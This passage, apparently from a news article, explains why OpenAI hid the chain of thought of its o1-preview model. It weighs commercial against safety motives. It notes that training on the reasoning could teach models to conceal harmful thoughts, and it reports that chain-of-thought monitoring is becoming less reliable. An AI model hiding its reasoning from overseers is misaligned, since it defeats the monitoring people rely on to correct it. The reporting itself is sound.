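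In other cases, the same decision served both commercial interest and safety. When OpenAI released its reasoning model o1-preview, it hid the model's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. OpenAI tries not to train models on the content of this reasoning, because doing so could teach them to conceal harmful thoughts. Customers who could read it might have pressed OpenAI to tidy it up. Hiding it also stopped rivals from using it to train their own models. Pachocki acknowledged this commercial benefit but said safety had been the bigger priority. The two motives would conflict if OpenAI had a highly profitable model whose reasoning it could no longer follow, and he reported that the company was already becoming less able to rely on chains of thought to monitor its models.
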